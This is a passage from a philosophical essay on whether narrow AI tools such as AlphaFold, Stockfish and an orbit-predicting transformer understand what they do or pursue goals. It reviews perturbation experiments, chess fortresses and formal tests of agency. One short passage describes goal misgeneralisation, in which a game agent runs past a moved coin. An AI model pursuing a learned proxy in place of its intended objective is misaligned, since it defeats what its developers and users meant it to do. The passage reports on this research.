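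Nobody has settled this dispute, but it matters less for narrow tools than one might expect. If Searle is right, his argument applies equally to the calculator, AlphaFold and a program that speaks perfect Chinese, so we can't use it to judge whether any of them understands more than another. A biologist who wonders whether AlphaFold understands proteins usually wants to know how well it will do on a protein unlike those it trained on.

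Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, asked whether people understand what their programs produce. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. He called the opacity "essential" if nobody with human abilities could know them all. A simulation of half a trillion steps is essentially opaque, although each step is simple physics. AlphaFold is even harder to follow because nobody can interpret its parameters.

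People can write every equation in a simulation and still not understand its result. When a simulated protein folds, a chemist has a record of where the atoms went, but she doesn't yet know which of the thousands of attractions between them mattered. To find out, she might remove a charge and run the program again.

Opacity doesn't show that the program lacks understanding, however. A chess master can't follow the activity of her own neurons, and nobody concludes that she doesn't understand chess. To find out what a program understands, researchers have to change its task or inputs and see what happens.

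### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that matched Kepler at predicting orbits had also learned Newton's law of gravitation. They used Newton's equations to generate ten million sequences of positions, each from a different invented solar system. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position in each sequence. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

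Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a related task, predicting gravitational forces. A few examples fit many possible rules, so the rule a network arrives at depends on what it has already learned. If this one kept track of masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples of the forces to work out the rest. The researchers gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the others badly.

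The researchers also trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. The program produced a different law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

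This test may be harsher than it looks, because the network may have lacked information that the comparison model had. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, m₁, but the planet's path hardly depends on m₁, so a record of its positions reveals little about that mass.

The paper's results for the board game Othello avoid this problem, since the moves so far determine the board completely. Networks trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move at least about 90 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The network had kept about as much information about the board as its original task required.

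Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead represented positions as ordinary numbers and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up. They also simplified the problem to one planet and a sun of fixed mass, which removes the difficulty about masses.

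The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could use, and tried to estimate physical quantities from its internal numbers with a linear formula. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the formula accounts for.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

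With a long record the network worked like Kepler, and with a short one it worked like Newton. Two positions are enough in Newtonian physics because

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where the acceleration a depends only on where the planet is now. A network that gets only two positions has to supply the last term somehow, so it isn't very surprising that the force turns up inside it.

More surprisingly, the Keplerian network made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is more reliable than a calculation from the last two. Rewarding accuracy can therefore lead a network to something other than the mechanism. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind would predict well in situations unlike its training data. There is good reason to expect this, since a second heavy body would pull the orbit out of its elliptical shape, and Newton's law can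 account for that by adding another force to the sum.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with the molecule attached to it. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether these models follow physics by disrupting the pocket and checking whether they still placed the molecule there.

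Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged residues help hold it in place. The researchers replaced all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways. First, they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the side chains that had held ATP. Second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket. Third, they replaced each residue with one as different as possible in size and polarity.

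With glycine, all four models in the study (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) still put ATP in its usual place. With phenylalanine, their predictions changed a little, but two models still left ATP entirely inside the blocked pocket, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes with AlphaFold 3 on a standard set of 285 complexes. After each kind of change, the model kept the molecule in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly.

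They checked their expectations with molecular dynamics simulations. ATP was in the bound state 61 per cent of the time with the normal pocket, 42 per cent with glycine, and never with either of the other two replacements. The predictions for those two replacements were therefore clearly wrong, but the glycine predictions were not clearly wrong, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone.

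The simulations also cast doubt on one of the researchers' own judgements. In another test, they added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which should weaken its binding to a different protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group was still bound 81 per cent of the time, and it mostly left only after the second was added. The three models that hardly moved the glucose were closer to the simulation in this test.

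Masters and colleagues have a simple explanation for why the models' predictions barely change. Most co-folding models rely heavily on an alignment of related proteins. If someone changes 11 residues, a search for related proteins will probably return the same ones as before, so the network receives nearly the same input and makes nearly the same prediction.

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, changed far more of the sequence. They replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the residues in 200 proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. The predictions of ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed much more, as one would expect if the alignment is largely responsible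 for the stability of AlphaFold's predictions.

Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the original protein, so this experiment shows that the program is insensitive, but not how often it is wrong. Nobody made the altered proteins to see what shape they take, or whether they fold at all. Better evidence comes from 15 proteins that can switch between two folds. Laboratory work had identified which mutations cause the switch, but AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold when the researchers introduced those mutations. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) also compares predictions with measurements. It reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 have limited accuracy in predicting how much a single mutation deforms a protein, particularly when the mutation is very disruptive.

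### Physics inside the networks

Researchers have found some physics inside the networks, although these results might suggest there is none. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied ESMFold, Boltz-1 and OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. For each network, they calculated the average difference between the internal numbers it assigns to positively and negatively charged residues. With this difference, a "charge direction", they could make a residue count as more positive or more negative without changing the sequence.

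In real proteins, opposite charges attract and can help hold together a hairpin, two strands lying side by side. Lu and colleagues took proteins with two helices joined by a loop, then pushed one helix towards positive charge and the other towards negative. This caused hairpins to form in all three networks. In ESMFold, they also gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart.

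This is better evidence than finding that the network represents charge, because it shows that the network uses charge, and in the direction physics requires. But the evidence covers only short stretches of protein, and the altered structures had low confidence scores. Some had broken chains or clashing atoms.

In *Match and Correct*, Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) tracked how OpenFold builds its estimate of the distances between residues over 48 layers. At the first layer, a linear formula could account for half the variation in the final distances, and by about layer 18 it could account for 83 per cent. The figure changed little until about layer 33, then rose to 93 per cent. They also checked whether the distances obeyed the triangle inequality, which states that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. Violations fell, rose, then fell again. The researchers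 suggest that the network alternates between gathering evolutionary evidence and correcting the geometry.

The distances between any points in space obey the triangle inequality, whether or not the points belong to a protein, so getting the geometry right does not show that a model has learned physics. Khire and colleagues describe two views of what AlphaFold 2 does. The first is that it recognises folds from evolutionary data and makes small adjustments. The second is that it has learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a shape suits a sequence. They note that both could be partly true.

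*Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) offers some support for the second view. Mehta, an independent researcher, weakened and slightly blurred AlphaFold 2's parameters in more and more layers. The predicted contacts in ubiquitin, a small protein, broke in the same order as in laboratory experiments, whereas random changes of equal size produced only garbled structures. But this result covers only one protein, and the method failed to bring out the second of the two known folds of another protein, KaiB.

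In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) concludes that the co-folding model Boltz-2 has both learned physics and memorised training data. A co-folding model can produce many shapes for the same protein, and Hasyim developed a way to sample even the rare ones and estimate the probability the model assigns to them. Boltz-2 reproduced physically reasonable movements but gave too much weight to shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data.

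That conclusion fits the other experiments, because a network can use charge and distance and still predict ATP in a blocked pocket if evidence from related proteins or memorized structures outweighs those cues. AlphaFold and similar models seem to represent part of the mechanism, but not reliably enough to use it when it conflicts with familiar patterns.

### Chess fortresses

A chess engine has the complete mechanism of its game, because its programmers gave it the rules. It can still misjudge positions that a beginner would get right. In a fortress, the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break through despite having more pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online post, shows a fortress where White has the extra pieces. Black can draw by moving the king back and forth, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning.

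The error follows from how the engine works. Its evaluation favours the side with more material, usually for good reason, and its search looks for moves that would change that evaluation. In a fortress, it finds none. The game ends in a draw only under the rule that applies after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, and this limit is normally far beyond the depth of the search. Stockfish corrects its evaluation when the limit is close enough for the search to reach.

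A person doesn't need to search that far. She notices that no white piece can get through, which covers every sequence of moves White could try. She can also explain this to someone else and recognise the same idea in a position with different pieces. The engine has the rules that imply this, but it can't draw the general conclusion. A system can therefore contain the mechanism and predict correctly without understanding.

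Some chess programs can recognise fortresses. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a computer tournament game in which the engine Leela Chess Zero, using a network they had trained, built a fortress against Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish evaluated the position at +7 in its own favour, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99 per cent chance of winning. The researchers' largest network, without any search, put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent and strongly favoured the only move that held the position.

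Monroe and Chalmers chose this example themselves, and according to the online post, Leela does no better than Stockfish on its positions. Learned networks may recognise some fortresses and miss others. Even so, the game is awkward for the physicist Roger Penrose, who has used blocked positions to argue that human understanding goes beyond computation. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) included positions associated with Penrose among their test puzzles. They suggest that an engine like AlphaZero settles on one good way of playing, which may work badly in positions it did not see in training. When they trained a single network to play in several styles, the resulting team of players solved more puzzles than AlphaZero, including some of Penrose's.

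Stockfish's weakness has lasted partly because it has so little effect on the engine's results. According to a comment on the post, methods for detecting fortresses exist, but developers accept a change to the engine only if it passes tests in games the engine plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, and detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The error therefore reflects the developers' priorities as much as the limits of what an engine could do.

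### What odd errors prove

On one reading, errors like these show that the program had found only a shallow pattern. If AlphaFold 3 understood why ATP binds, it wouldn't leave ATP in a pocket full of phenylalanine. If Stockfish understood why extra rooks are valuable, it wouldn't treat rooks that can never do anything as an advantage. Correct answers in ordinary cases then give little evidence of understanding, because the shallow pattern and the real mechanism lead to the same answers there.

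The other reading comes from research on image recognition. Changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make a network label a dog as a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, argues that such changes can contain real information about dogs and cats that people don't use, whereas many researchers had thought the networks were responding to meaningless quirks. The team altered photographs in this way and gave each one the network's mistaken label, so that nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these photographs alone. It classified about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories. It must have learned to do this from the tiny changes, because the labels didn't match anything else in the photographs.

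The protein models' reliance on alignments looks like a case of this. If hundreds of related proteins share a pocket, the next natural relative very probably has it too. AlphaFold 3 makes errors when researchers write a sequence that evolution never produced and the alignment fails to reflect the change. The orbit network with a long memory is another case, because its ellipses are real and gave better predictions than forces did. The five laws of gravity are not a case, because they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and a real feature should stay the same.

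But a feature can reliably predict an outcome without being the mechanism that produces it. A falling barometer predicts a storm, although pushing the needle down won't cause one. In the binding-site experiments, researchers changed the cause of binding but left the features that usually accompany it intact, and the models' predictions mostly followed those features. Ilyas's reading explains why relying on such features is usually sensible, but they are still not the mechanism. The difference matters a great deal to anyone designing a new protein, who is deliberately leaving the range of cases in which the two agree.

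As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, odd errors alone can't settle whether intelligence requires more than this. People also do many things well without representing the mechanism. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that it seems to climb at a steady rate, without knowing the equations for its path. If a gust of wind or a trick ball made this method fail, the fielder would soon notice and try something else. Stockfish, by contrast, kept its winning score for more than 100 moves while making no progress. AlphaFold 3 attaches a confidence score to its predictions, which could serve as a warning, but in Feldman and colleagues' tests the average was still 0.62, just above the usual threshold for high confidence, after they had replaced a fifth of the residues. Requiring an intelligent system to understand everything it does well seems too strict. It is more reasonable to expect the system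 to have some way to detect when a pattern it relies on has stopped working. With narrow tools, users mostly have to do this themselves.

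## Whether an intelligent system needs goals

A system needs a standard for what counts as working to notice that a pattern has stopped working. A goal provides one, which is part of the appeal of defining intelligence by goals. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some 70 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* and proposed their own, which is based on achieving goals. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence", and that without one a system merely behaves.

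Other definitions leave goals out. The psychologist Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence in 1921 as the ability to think abstractly. If Sutton is right, though, a lack of goals may keep AlphaFold from being intelligent, regardless of how accurate or narrow it is or how well it captures physics.

### Learning without goals, and goals without learning

In the everyday sense, a program has a goal in use if its outputs steer events towards a particular result. A program can do this whether or not it learned anything, so all four combinations exist:

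| | No goal in use | Goal in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not learn** | physics simulation | hand-written chess engine |
| **Learned** | AlphaFold | reinforcement-learning agent |

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 this way, and during a match it chooses actions that help it win. A hand-written chess engine also chooses moves that help it win, although it never learned anything. AlphaFold learned a great deal, but it only returns the coordinates of a protein's atoms and has no influence on what happens next.

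The calculator belongs in the same category as the simulation. Today's Stockfish falls between the two kinds of game player because only its evaluation is learned. DENDRAL is harder to place because it ranked structures by how well they explained a spectrum, which looks a little like pursuing an explanation, but a chemist decided what to do with the list.

AlphaFold's training had an objective, which was to reduce the error in its predicted structures, but this does not by itself make its place in the table wrong. A training objective is a measure that developers use to adjust a program's parameters, and the finished program need not pursue it and may pursue something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, because it had learned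 to go right even though training had rewarded it for getting the coin. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) discusses this kind of failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, as a danger in advanced systems.

The user's purpose is different again. A biologist may run AlphaFold to look for a drug, and a tournament official may run Stockfish to catch a cheat, but neither program has any information about drugs or cheating. (The "objectives" in the EU's AI Act raise a similar question about whose objectives they are.)

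Sutton and Patel disagreed partly because they meant different things by "goal". Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next piece of text. Sutton answered that this isn't a goal, because predicting text doesn't influence what the text will be. He seems right that prediction isn't a goal the models have in use, since it describes how developers train them. But Patel also mentioned models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton accepted that a system working on a mathematical problem can have the goal of finding a proof.

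### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, one traces the effects of electricity through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice unless something has broken. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes that it runs as designed. From the intentional stance, one treats the computer as rational, works out the best move given its goal and its information, and expects it to play that move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for anyone, even their designers, to predict from the design stance. He wrote that an opponent could refuse to treat such a machine as having goals, but would then have to accept losing to it.

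The intentional stance doesn't help explain a falling stone's motion. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws already do. A thermostat is a less clear-cut case, because it makes little difference whether we say that it wants the room at 20 degrees or that it switches the boiler on below 20 degrees.

The intentional stance is most useful in chess. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, estimates that only about half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the rest. Engines are now so strong that no person can reliably work out their best move, but the stance still predicts that the engine will win. It fails in a fortress, where the stronger side cannot break through. A rational player would accept the draw, but Stockfish keeps scoring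 the position as winning, which only the design stance predicts.

One worry about attributing goals is that anyone can invent a goal for anything. Dennett's example was the lectern in front of him, which one could credit with a desire to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, so the desire adds no predictive power.

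In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) model a system as a process with inputs and outputs, and a goal as an event whose probability the system maximises. They prove that every such system has at least one consistent description in terms of goals and beliefs, although the description may be trivial. We can therefore describe a calculator as wanting to show correct sums without learning anything about calculators. It is more useful to ask whether the goal explains more about the system's behaviour than a plain rule would.

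Whether a system has beliefs and desires might still depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everyone's movements from the particles alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so people might seem to them to have no beliefs or desires. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless different finger movements and sounds, all with the same effect on the market. Someone who saw only particles would not see what those movements and sounds have in common. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

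He also accepts that a thermostat is a very poor example of a system with beliefs. Hardly anything inside it is about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different equipment. If it could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the windows for draughts, it would be much harder to put to another job and would begin to respond when its surroundings changed.

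In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett thinks that attributing a goal should unify behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated, as well as predict it successfully. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells, and a purely physiological account is unlikely to show what these behaviours have in common. But a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. The chess engine is a puzzling case under this condition. One search procedure produces all its moves, but to describe that procedure is already to describe a search for the best outcome for the engine's own side.

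### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records what a system receives and what it does, then compares two kinds of description. A rule-based description treats the system as a device and states directly which output follows which input. A goal-based description treats it as an agent. It names a result and predicts that the system will usually take whichever action best brings that result about. The probability that the system is an agent is then

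P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the goal-based descriptions, taken together, gave to what the system actually did, and M_d is the same for the rule-based descriptions. The formula assumes that the two kinds were equally likely before the observer saw anything.

"Taken together" means a weighted sum. In the general version of the theory, a description ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter descriptions count for more, much as simpler environments do in the Legg-Hutter measure.

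Suppose one goal and one rule each predict everything a system does, and each takes 10 bits to state. Then M_g and M_d are both 2⁻¹⁰, and the probability that the system is an agent is 50 per cent. Orseau and colleagues regard the thermostat as roughly this case because its goal and rule are about equally simple. If the rule takes only 7 bits, M_d is 2⁻⁷, eight times as large as M_g, and the probability that the system is a device is 8/9, or about 89 per cent. A poorer fit can cancel that advantage. If the shorter rule gave each of three observed actions a probability of only one half, M_d would fall by a factor of eight and the probability would return to 50 per cent.

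AlphaGo contains a network that can play Go well without any search, by mapping each board position directly to a move. Mechanically, it is about as pure a device as there is. But a rule-based description of it would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so by this method of comparing description lengths, the network is an agent.

#### The balloon experiments

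Orseau and colleagues tried the method on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their goal-based descriptions covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. Their rule-based descriptions could use only the object's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) rule tables.

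Each score in the table below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the object's path under the descriptions, so a lower score means a better prediction. The difference between the two scores determines the odds.

| What the object did | Device score | Agent score | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 250 million to 1 for a device |
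| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

An object that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because a simple rule about turning at walls predicted its path better than any of the four goals did. An observer might still be tempted to say that it wanted to avoid the walls.

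The random path shows a weakness of the method. An observer who gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than the score for either kind of description. The formula cannot show that neither fits, so "device" here only means the better of two poor explanations.

The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. The object that changed direction was overwhelmingly classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues had allowed for agents that change goals. When they assumed a fixed goal, the agent score for the same path rose from 30.3 to 92.1, which favors the device explanation by about a trillion to one.

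Another difficulty is that descriptions of goals are short partly because the observer does the planning. "It wants to win at Go" predicts a particular move only if someone works out which moves win, and the formula doesn't count that work. Orseau and colleagues noticed that, under one way of weighting the descriptions, this could make almost everything look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length in that case. For a 10-bit goal, doubling the penalty makes an agent 1,024 times less likely, so this technical choice can easily reverse a close verdict.

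Xu and Rivera note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Xu and Rivera's own measure is how much more likely a pattern of behaviour would be if it were chosen to earn a reward than if it were chosen at random. To try a version of it on a language model, they trained some copies with feedback on a single piece of each text and others with feedback on every piece. A classifier could fairly often tell the copies apart by their internal activity. This suggests that the type of training affects a model's internal activity, but it is far from identifying a goal in the model.

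### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. It objects that Orseau and colleagues consider only a system's actual behaviour, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The description "it wants to stop the water" fits the rock's actual behaviour very well, but the rock is not an agent under the paper's definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

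Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to find out. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. The figures also swap if the experimenters leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse slips 75 per cent of the time. In that case, the mouse has to aim left in order to end up on the right.

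The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If they gave it cheese wherever it ended up, it would no longer have reason to adjust to changes in the ice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room, making the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat to switch the cooler on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They think simple systems often get much of their apparent purpose from their makers.

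Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. If the rewards change during training, the program learns to act differently, so the training process is an agent. The finished program usually isn't, because its parameters no longer change. But the language models that adapt during an ARC-AGI-3 game seem to meet the criterion within that game, even though their parameters are fixed.

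The new criterion still depends on the observer's choices. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which quantities the observer includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the analysis will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The observer must also decide where the system ends, and that choice can greatly affect the result, as in the thermostat example.

### Both criteria on the five programs

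Neither paper measured programs like the five test cases. The verdicts below follow from the papers' reasoning, and some are debatable.

| Program | Does a goal explain it better than a rule? | Would the program alone act differently if its outputs had other consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | no | no |
| Physics simulation | no | no |
| DENDRAL | unclear | no |
| Chess engine | yes | partly |
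| AlphaFold | yes, for natural proteins | no |

Describing a calculator as having a goal, such as "show the correct answer", only makes the description longer, because specifying which answers are correct takes as long as stating the rules of arithmetic. One could also say that a simulated protein wants to fold, just as one could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but only the equations give each atom's position at the next step.

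If DENDRAL had a goal, it was to find the structure that explained a spectrum. One can use that goal to predict its output well for the families of compounds it handled well, but one has to know the chemists' rules to predict how it would go wrong on other families.

The criteria conflict most sharply over AlphaFold. The short description "It tries to give the protein's real shape" predicts its output closely for most natural proteins, whereas the program's parameters take billions of bits to write out. AlphaFold is therefore an agent by the method of Orseau and colleagues, for the same reason as AlphaGo's network. But AlphaFold would make the same predictions even if they began to have terrible consequences, so it isn't an agent by the criterion of Kenton and colleagues.

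The first of those verdicts is less secure than it looks, because the goal doesn't explain AlphaFold's errors. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, which take up roughly three billion bits at 32 bits each. Suppose the goal leaves 10,000 bits of each prediction unexplained, because the predicted positions differ slightly from the real ones. The full list of parameters predicts every digit, so after about 300,000 proteins the rule-based description would be shorter than the goal plus the bits it leaves unexplained. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures. An observer who had seen a few hundred would call it an agent, but might call it a device after seeing them all. The figure of 10,000 bits is invented, but the same reversal will eventually occur for any imperfect program that always gives the same output for the same input, provided the goal has to be simple.

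A more basic problem is that the method can't easily distinguish a program that pursues a result from one that is merely good at giving right answers, because both give the answers we would expect from something that wanted to be right. Kenton and colleagues' criterion does distinguish them.

Their criterion is also hard to apply to the chess engine. Suppose the rules changed so that a player won by being checkmated. Without being told, the engine would keep trying to checkmate its opponent and would lose. If someone changed the rule in its code, the search would immediately look for ways to get its own king mated, although its evaluation of distant positions would be badly wrong. A person can be told the new rule in a sentence, and nobody would call that rebuilding the person. Whether the engine passes depends on whether changing the line of code counts as informing the engine or rebuilding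 it.

If the test includes the makers, all five programs pass, so it doesn't separate them. If people had needed something else, engineers would have designed the calculator differently, and DeepMind would have trained AlphaFold differently. The rock in the pipe also passes if a plumber chose it for its size.

### A machine that only answers questions

Some researchers have proposed building advanced AI that does nothing except answer questions. If such a machine gave excellent answers, whether about the cause of a disease, the proof of a theorem or the meaning of a poem, it would be very odd to call it unintelligent because it had no goals.

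Someone who thinks intelligence requires goals could reply that the machine has the goal of answering correctly. But then AlphaFold and the calculator have goals too, and the requirement excludes as little as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition did. Sutton is stricter, and says that a system that only makes accurate predictions has no goal, because its predictions don't change the world. This excludes AlphaFold, but it seems to exclude the machine as well.

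A better reply is that the machine could not answer hard questions without pursuing goals along the way. To find a proof, it would have to try an approach, detect that the approach was failing and choose another. This is plausible, and it fits what Sutton grants about mathematics. But these goals come from the person asking, and they end when the answer is complete. They are very different from an animal's lasting wants, which Sutton seems to have in mind when he says that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

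Some neurological patients seem to have lost most of their self-started goals but kept their intelligence. In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who, after damage to structures deep in both sides of the brain, would sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds were empty. Yet they could do tasks that other people gave them, and their scores on intelligence tests were often close to normal. These cases count against requiring an intelligent system to have goals of its own, but they leave open whether it must be able to work towards goals that someone gives it.

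Sutton's main argument is that without a goal nothing is better or worse, so there is nothing to learn. This may be true of a system that has to learn from its own actions, but a standard can also come from outside the system. For example, a predicted protein structure is right if it matches what laboratories find, whether or not the program was trying to be right. Sutton's argument therefore supports a link between goals and one kind of learning, but not the broader claim that goals are the essence of intelligence.

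Sutton's position has also shifted, or at least become harder to defend. *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on an essay he published in 2016, reports that he then followed Dennett in saying that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand it. On that view, language models have goals if it is useful to describe them that way, and people who give them long tasks find it useful every day. If intelligence depends on having a goal, and having a goal depends on the observer, then intelligence also depends on the observer.

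Others separate intelligence from agency at the start. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper by an author at the company Wyrde AI, holds that an agent needs perception, intent, a sense of what matters, limits on what it may do, and feedback. A system that lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable. On this view, a system can be intelligent without being an agent, which is how most people would describe the answering machine. The thermostat shows the reverse, since it steers towards a result with almost no intelligence.

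AlphaFold's lack of a goal in use is a weak reason to deny that it is intelligent, and a chess engine's pursuit of a win is a weak reason to call the engine intelligent. If someone asked a question-answering machine how to play chess when being checkmated wins the game, it would work out a strategy without having a goal of winning. The chess engine could not do this until a programmer changed its code, and AlphaFold cannot take the question as input.

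## When a person or an AI agent uses the tool

AlphaFold can't explain why a drug has stopped working in a patient, but a biologist can use it to investigate. If she suspects a mutation, she can run the protein's sequence with and without it and compare the two predicted shapes. She may also order a laboratory test, knowing that the program often misses the effect of a single mutation. She decides what to test and how far to trust the results, and uses AlphaFold only to predict the shapes.

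Someone who asks whether this work was intelligent could mean AlphaFold, the biologist, the engineers at DeepMind, or the biologist and AlphaFold as one system. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the tool's makers, which leaves out what the user does. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best-known argument for treating a person and a tool as one system.

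### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument then runs:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind. Her memory held the belief, which helps to explain why she went there.
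2. Otto's notebook does for him what Inga's memory does for her. It held the address all along, and he trusts it without a second thought.
3. What makes something a belief is the part it plays in guiding thought and action, not whether it lies inside the skull.
4. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

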